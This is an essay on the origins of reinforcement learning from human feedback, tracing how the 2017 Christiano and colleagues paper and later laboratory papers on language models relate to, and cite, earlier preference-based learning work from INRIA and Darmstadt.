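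They therefore asked the contractors to ignore how the program had got into its situation, including whether one player had more lives or had reached a later level. If a player was already dead when the clip began, the contractors were to treat its play as average. A person who follows these rules when comparing the two pendulum clips prefers the one with the lucky start, as the formula requires.

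The two clips that a rater compares generally start in different states, which makes the rater's choice harder to interpret. Christiano and colleagues write that their method "overcomes this difficulty" even when the raters don't understand the algorithm. Their evidence is that the policies learned, but they never compared the method with a version in which both clips start in the same state, so it remains unknown how much different starting states hurt learning.

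### What the team said it owed

The preprint cites eight papers from the European groups. Three come from INRIA (2011, 2012 and 2014) and five from Darmstadt and its collaborators: the 2012 framework, the preliminary survey of 2013, both of Daniel's papers on ratings, and the 2016 method. It cites neither *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, one of the two founding papers of 2011, nor any of the work on policy racing.

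The team cites most of these papers only in lists but is more specific about four. It writes that its algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as INRIA's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that its way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. It also describes its use of uncertainty to choose questions as similar to Daniel's first paper, though the similarity is limited. The Darmstadt robot used uncertainty to decide whether to ask at all, while the 2017 program asked at a planned rate and used disagreement only to pick the clips.

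The preprint claims several differences from INRIA's work. The first, that its tasks are harder, is correct. INRIA's hardest problem in those two papers was a bicycle described by four numbers, and its grid world had 25 states. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari programs worked from the pixels on the screen.

According to the preprint, the INRIA researchers could also assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The utility was a weighted sum, but in the 2012 paper Akrour and colleagues obtained the features by clustering the learner's sensor readings, and emphasised that this required no knowledge of the task. The description fits the 2014 paper better, at least for the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where nine features covered chosen combinations of angle and speed. The conference version omits this claim and mentions only that its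 own tasks are much more complex.

The third difference is that INRIA's experts judged whole trajectories, though not all of these were long. A bicycle run could last 30,000 steps, but the Nao robot's demonstrations had only ten. The conference version estimates that a whole trajectory takes about ten times as long to judge as a clip. The preprint's figure of a hundred times as many comparisons as INRIA is about right, since 700 comparisons is 47 times APRIL's 15, and 5,500 is 367 times as many. But the experts in the 2012 paper and in most of the 2014 experiments were programs, and neither paper reports how long a person took, so the figure for INRIA's human time in both versions of the 2017 paper is an estimate.

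The preprint's description of Wilson and colleagues' method, with its assumed target policy and its simulated experts, is accurate.

The preprint's related-work section lists the 2016 Darmstadt paper, whose method was the closest European one to the new method, but does not describe it or explain how the new method differs. The main differences were the deep networks, the short clips and the human raters. Christiano and colleagues presented scale as their key contribution, not the idea of learning a reward from comparisons, and described their results as the first evidence that such methods could work economically with the best reinforcement learning systems of the time. The evidence was experimental, and a reviewer who recommended accepting their paper for the conference noted that it contained "little theory and no guarantees".

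## How later laboratory papers cited the European work

Christiano and colleagues cited eight papers from the European groups in 2017. Over the next five years, six papers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic extended the method from Atari games to AI assistants. The European names quickly disappeared from their reference lists.

The first two of these papers appeared in November 2018. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined comparisons with recordings of a skilled player. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out a research programme for building systems that do what their users intend.

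The other four papers are about language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise text. People picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained larger models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's assistant.

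The table lists the European papers that each of them cites, by first author and year.

| Paper | Akrour | Fürnkranz | Wirth | Daniel | Busa-Fekete | What the citations support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 2011, 2012, 2014 | 2012 | 2013, 2016 | 2014, 2015 | – | Earlier work, some of it with the same basic approach |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 2012 | – | 2013, 2016, 2017 | 2015 | – | Much work on human ratings and rankings already exists |
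| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | 2012, 2014 | 2012 | 2017 | – | – | Preferences between trajectories are one kind of feedback |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### From "a large body of work" to no mention

The European citations stop after November 2018, and the descriptions of earlier work get vaguer at the same time. Ibarz and colleagues refer to "a large body of work" and name ten papers, five of them from the European groups. Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history of work" on learning from people, but cite only recent papers that use deep networks there. Stiennon and colleagues place the 2017 experiment in "a related line of research". In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was "originally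 developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", citing the Atari papers of 2017 and 2018.

Three of the four language-model papers cite the 2017 experiment but not its predecessors. In the fourth, Bai and colleagues cite neither and trace their method back only to the paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain the missing citations, because each of the six papers has at least two authors who also worked on the 2017 paper. Christiano, for example, co-wrote the OpenAI papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the Anthropic paper and left out their own earlier work, on which the method is based. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that a paper had no influence.

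The change of subject probably matters more. The language-model papers are aimed at readers who work on language, and the earlier research they discuss is mostly about translation, dialogue and summarising. But both 2018 papers came mainly from DeepMind, while the later four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so citation habits at each company could also explain the pattern.

The 2023 paper on Nash learning by Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind is about language models, but it cites the European work. It deals with preferences that no utility function can represent. The 2017 experiment did not address that problem, so Munos and colleagues had a reason to look to earlier work.

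A reader who follows references can also reach the European work in two steps. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both cite the 2018 research programme by Leike and colleagues, which cites INRIA's *APRIL*.

The language-model papers cite work from Darmstadt, but by a different group from Fürnkranz's. Iryna Gurevych, who leads research on language processing at the university, worked with Florian Böhm and others on a 2019 paper on learning a reward function from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries. Stiennon and colleagues name it as one of two works they follow, along with the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who describe Böhm's work as concurrent with their own. OpenAI's citations can't show whether Gurevych's group drew on the work of Fürnkranz's group.

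### Two accounts of where RLHF came from

Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to work on simulated robots and Atari games. This is wrong as a history of learning from comparisons, because INRIA had trained a physical robot that way in 2013. The claim is defensible if RLHF means only the technique that OpenAI used.

By 2023 the narrower meaning of RLHF was common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a simpler way to train language models on preferences, describes RLHF as first fitting a reward model to human preferences, then fine-tuning a large language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the original. Nothing from INRIA or Darmstadt fits that description, because none of it involved a language model. Much of the disagreement about RLHF's origins is about what the name covers. Akrour, who treats RLHF and preference-based reinforcement learning as synonyms,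 would put the beginning at least six years before the Atari experiment.

Academic authors have continued to cite the older work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Timo Kaufmann, Paul Weng, Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier, cites three of Wirth's papers, from 2013, 2016 and 2017, alongside OpenAI's work on summarising books. Hüllermeier also co-wrote one of the founding papers of 2011. The survey calls the 2017 Darmstadt survey a "direct precursor" to itself. This is good evidence that the later survey grew out of the earlier one, but it doesn't show how OpenAI came to its method.

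Papers that use the older name don't always give the longer history. *B-Pref*, a benchmark for "preference-based reinforcement learning", credits Christiano and colleagues with the framework for using human preferences in deep reinforcement learning. That attribution is fair because it is limited to deep reinforcement learning.

Most of these accounts of RLHF's origins come from people with a stake in the matter. Hüllermeier and Akrour helped to found the field that they describe as its ancestor. Christiano and Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, also co-wrote the 2017 paper that it names as the origin.

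### Earlier, but not alone

The first papers from INRIA and Darmstadt appeared almost six years before the 2017 experiment, so they could have influenced it, but other work could have too.

The best known is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. A person watches the program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals and chooses actions it predicts will be approved. TAMER therefore learned a model of human judgment before either European founding paper appeared. Christiano and colleagues cite three works by Knox and three from INRIA.

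TAMER can't be the source of the comparisons, because its trainer reacts to what the program has just done and never chooses between two attempts. The more serious rival to the European work is that of Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State. When Ibarz and colleagues first mention preferences between trajectories, they cite only Wilson and colleagues and the 2017 experiment. They cite the European work later, in a long list.

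This rival derives partly from INRIA's work. Wilson and colleagues presented their short clips as an improvement on INRIA's long demonstrations, and the 2017 team acknowledged following the Wilson group's way of collecting feedback. This is one of the best-documented routes from the European work to RLHF, although INRIA's researchers didn't use short clips themselves.

### What a citation is worth

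By citing INRIA's papers of 2012 and 2014, Christiano and colleagues let readers know that an earlier method had the same basic structure. Ibarz and colleagues cited a list of papers in one sentence, and could have dropped any one of them without changing its point.

The citations by Leike and colleagues are equally brief. One sentence cites four European papers for the phrase "preferences over trajectories" and also covers demonstrations, scores and several other kinds of feedback. The two papers from November 2018 classify TAMER differently, one as feedback on the policy and the other as feedback on value, although Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote both. Citations like these direct readers to a literature but are weak evidence that anyone built on it.

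This objection isn't enough to dismiss the 2017 acknowledgement, which is about the algorithm as a whole. But the phrase "follows the same basic approach" could mean either that the team started from INRIA's method or that it noticed the similarity afterwards.

### Taking the method apart

The later authors name other sources for several parts of their method, so its similarity to the European work is weaker evidence that it descended from that work.

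| Part of the method | European version | Source that the later authors name |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | INRIA's ranking SVM, 2011 | Research on ranking search results (Stiennon and colleagues) |
| Limit on how far the policy moves | REPS updates at Darmstadt, 2016 | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 and 2019 (Ziegler and colleagues) |
| Choosing which outputs to ask about | Expected utility of selection at INRIA, 2012 | General research on active learning (Ziegler and colleagues) |
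| Adding demonstrations to comparisons | Proposal in the 2017 Darmstadt survey | Hester and colleagues, 2018 (Ibarz and colleagues) |

The first row points to a common source. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modelling came from *learning to rank*, the branch of machine learning that puts search results in order. They cite Thorsten Joachims's 2002 study of search engines, which trained a ranking SVM on the links that people clicked. INRIA used the same kind of algorithm to rank robot behaviours. Since both methods descend from work on search engines, they would look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

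The limit on the policy is the most tempting similarity, because the formulas nearly match. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model departs from the original one, and they give the best possible policy as

new probability ∝ original probability · exp( r / β )

where r is the reward of an output and β sets the strength of the penalty. The REPS solution used at Darmstadt has Q − V in place of r and η in place of β. But this is simply the answer to a mathematical problem. Anyone who maximises an average score while limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence arrives at a formula of this shape. Ziegler and colleagues say where they found the idea, in Natasha Jaques's work on fine-tuning models with rewards from music theory and later on dialogue.

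INRIA's main concern from 2012 to 2014 was choosing good questions, and the laboratories made little use of that work. Ibarz and colleagues tried the 2017 method of picking clips on which several reward models disagree. It slowed training and did no better than random selection, so they went back to picking clips at random. Ziegler and colleagues point out that existing techniques could select batches of text for people to judge, and cite four general papers on active learning. None is from INRIA or from Daniel's group at Darmstadt, which had worked on the same problem for learned rewards.

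The last row is harder to interpret. The Darmstadt survey suggested estimating a utility function from demonstrations and refining it with comparisons. A year after its publication, Ibarz and colleagues trained a policy to imitate a skilled player and then improved it with comparisons. In one version they also turned the demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each clip from the program's first attempts with a random clip of the player and recording the player's as better. This produced 1,000 extra comparisons without asking anyone to judge them.

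Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

Ibarz and colleagues cite the survey but don't credit it with this idea. They had another source available, an algorithm that Hester and colleagues at DeepMind had built to learn Atari games from demonstrations and the ordinary game score. Ibarz and colleagues used that algorithm and its recorded demonstrations, but replaced the score with the reward model from 2017.

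### Similarities that run the wrong way

The language-model papers are closer to INRIA's early work than to the 2017 experiment in how they assign reward. The 2017 reward model gave each step a reward and summed the rewards over a clip. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scores only the complete summary. In the Darmstadt survey's terms, this is a utility for the whole trajectory, like INRIA's in 2012.

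The comparisons also changed, because two summaries of the same post start from the same text and neither has a better starting point. Wilson and colleagues had also given both clips the same starting point in 2012, but the clips compared in the 2017 experiment generally had different ones.

Yet Stiennon and colleagues cite neither INRIA nor Wilson, and nothing suggests that they were returning to the older designs. The task is enough to explain both choices, since a summary is short enough to judge as a whole and comparing two summaries makes sense only if they are about the same thing. If methods can come to resemble INRIA's for such ordinary reasons, similarity is weak evidence of influence in other cases too.

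The same caution applies to alternating between training and collecting human feedback. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on fresh human comparisons, and listed this as a difference from InstructGPT. INRIA's robots had updated after every answer since 2011. But Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason to keep collecting answers during training, because a reward model trained only on the original model's text may misjudge the new text that training produces. They also found constant updating awkward, and recommended collecting answers in large batches instead.

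### Contact and independent discovery

Evidence of personal contact would strengthen the case, but the acknowledgements contain little. Ibarz, Leike, Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues thank dozens of people by name, none of whom is Akrour, Sebag, Schoenauer, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier, Wirth, Daniel or Busa-Fekete.

The nearest link is that Ibarz and colleagues thank Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, who had worked on the demonstration algorithm. Both also co-wrote a 2016 paper, included in the list of ten, on learning a reward function from scores that people give to whole trajectories. So the DeepMind team did get advice from researchers who had worked on learning rewards from human judgments, though neither was from the three European groups. The lack of an acknowledgement to those groups is only weak evidence that there was no contact, since researchers also meet at conferences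 without recording it.

Finally, the laboratories might have reached the same method without the Europeans. Ziegler and colleagues give an example of how that can happen. In an early version of their experiment, people rated text from 1 to 10. Careful raters often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to better text. Careless raters were also hard to catch because they could give almost everything a 7 or an 8. The team switched to asking which output was best, and tests with simulated answers suggested that this lost little information.

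A team could run into that problem without reading a robotics paper. But three members of this team had worked on the 2017 experiment, which already used comparisons because people made them more consistently, so they were hardly starting fresh. Evidence of independent invention would have to date from before June 2017. The reference list of Christiano and colleagues shows that they knew the European work by the time they published, but not whether any of them had read it when their project began.
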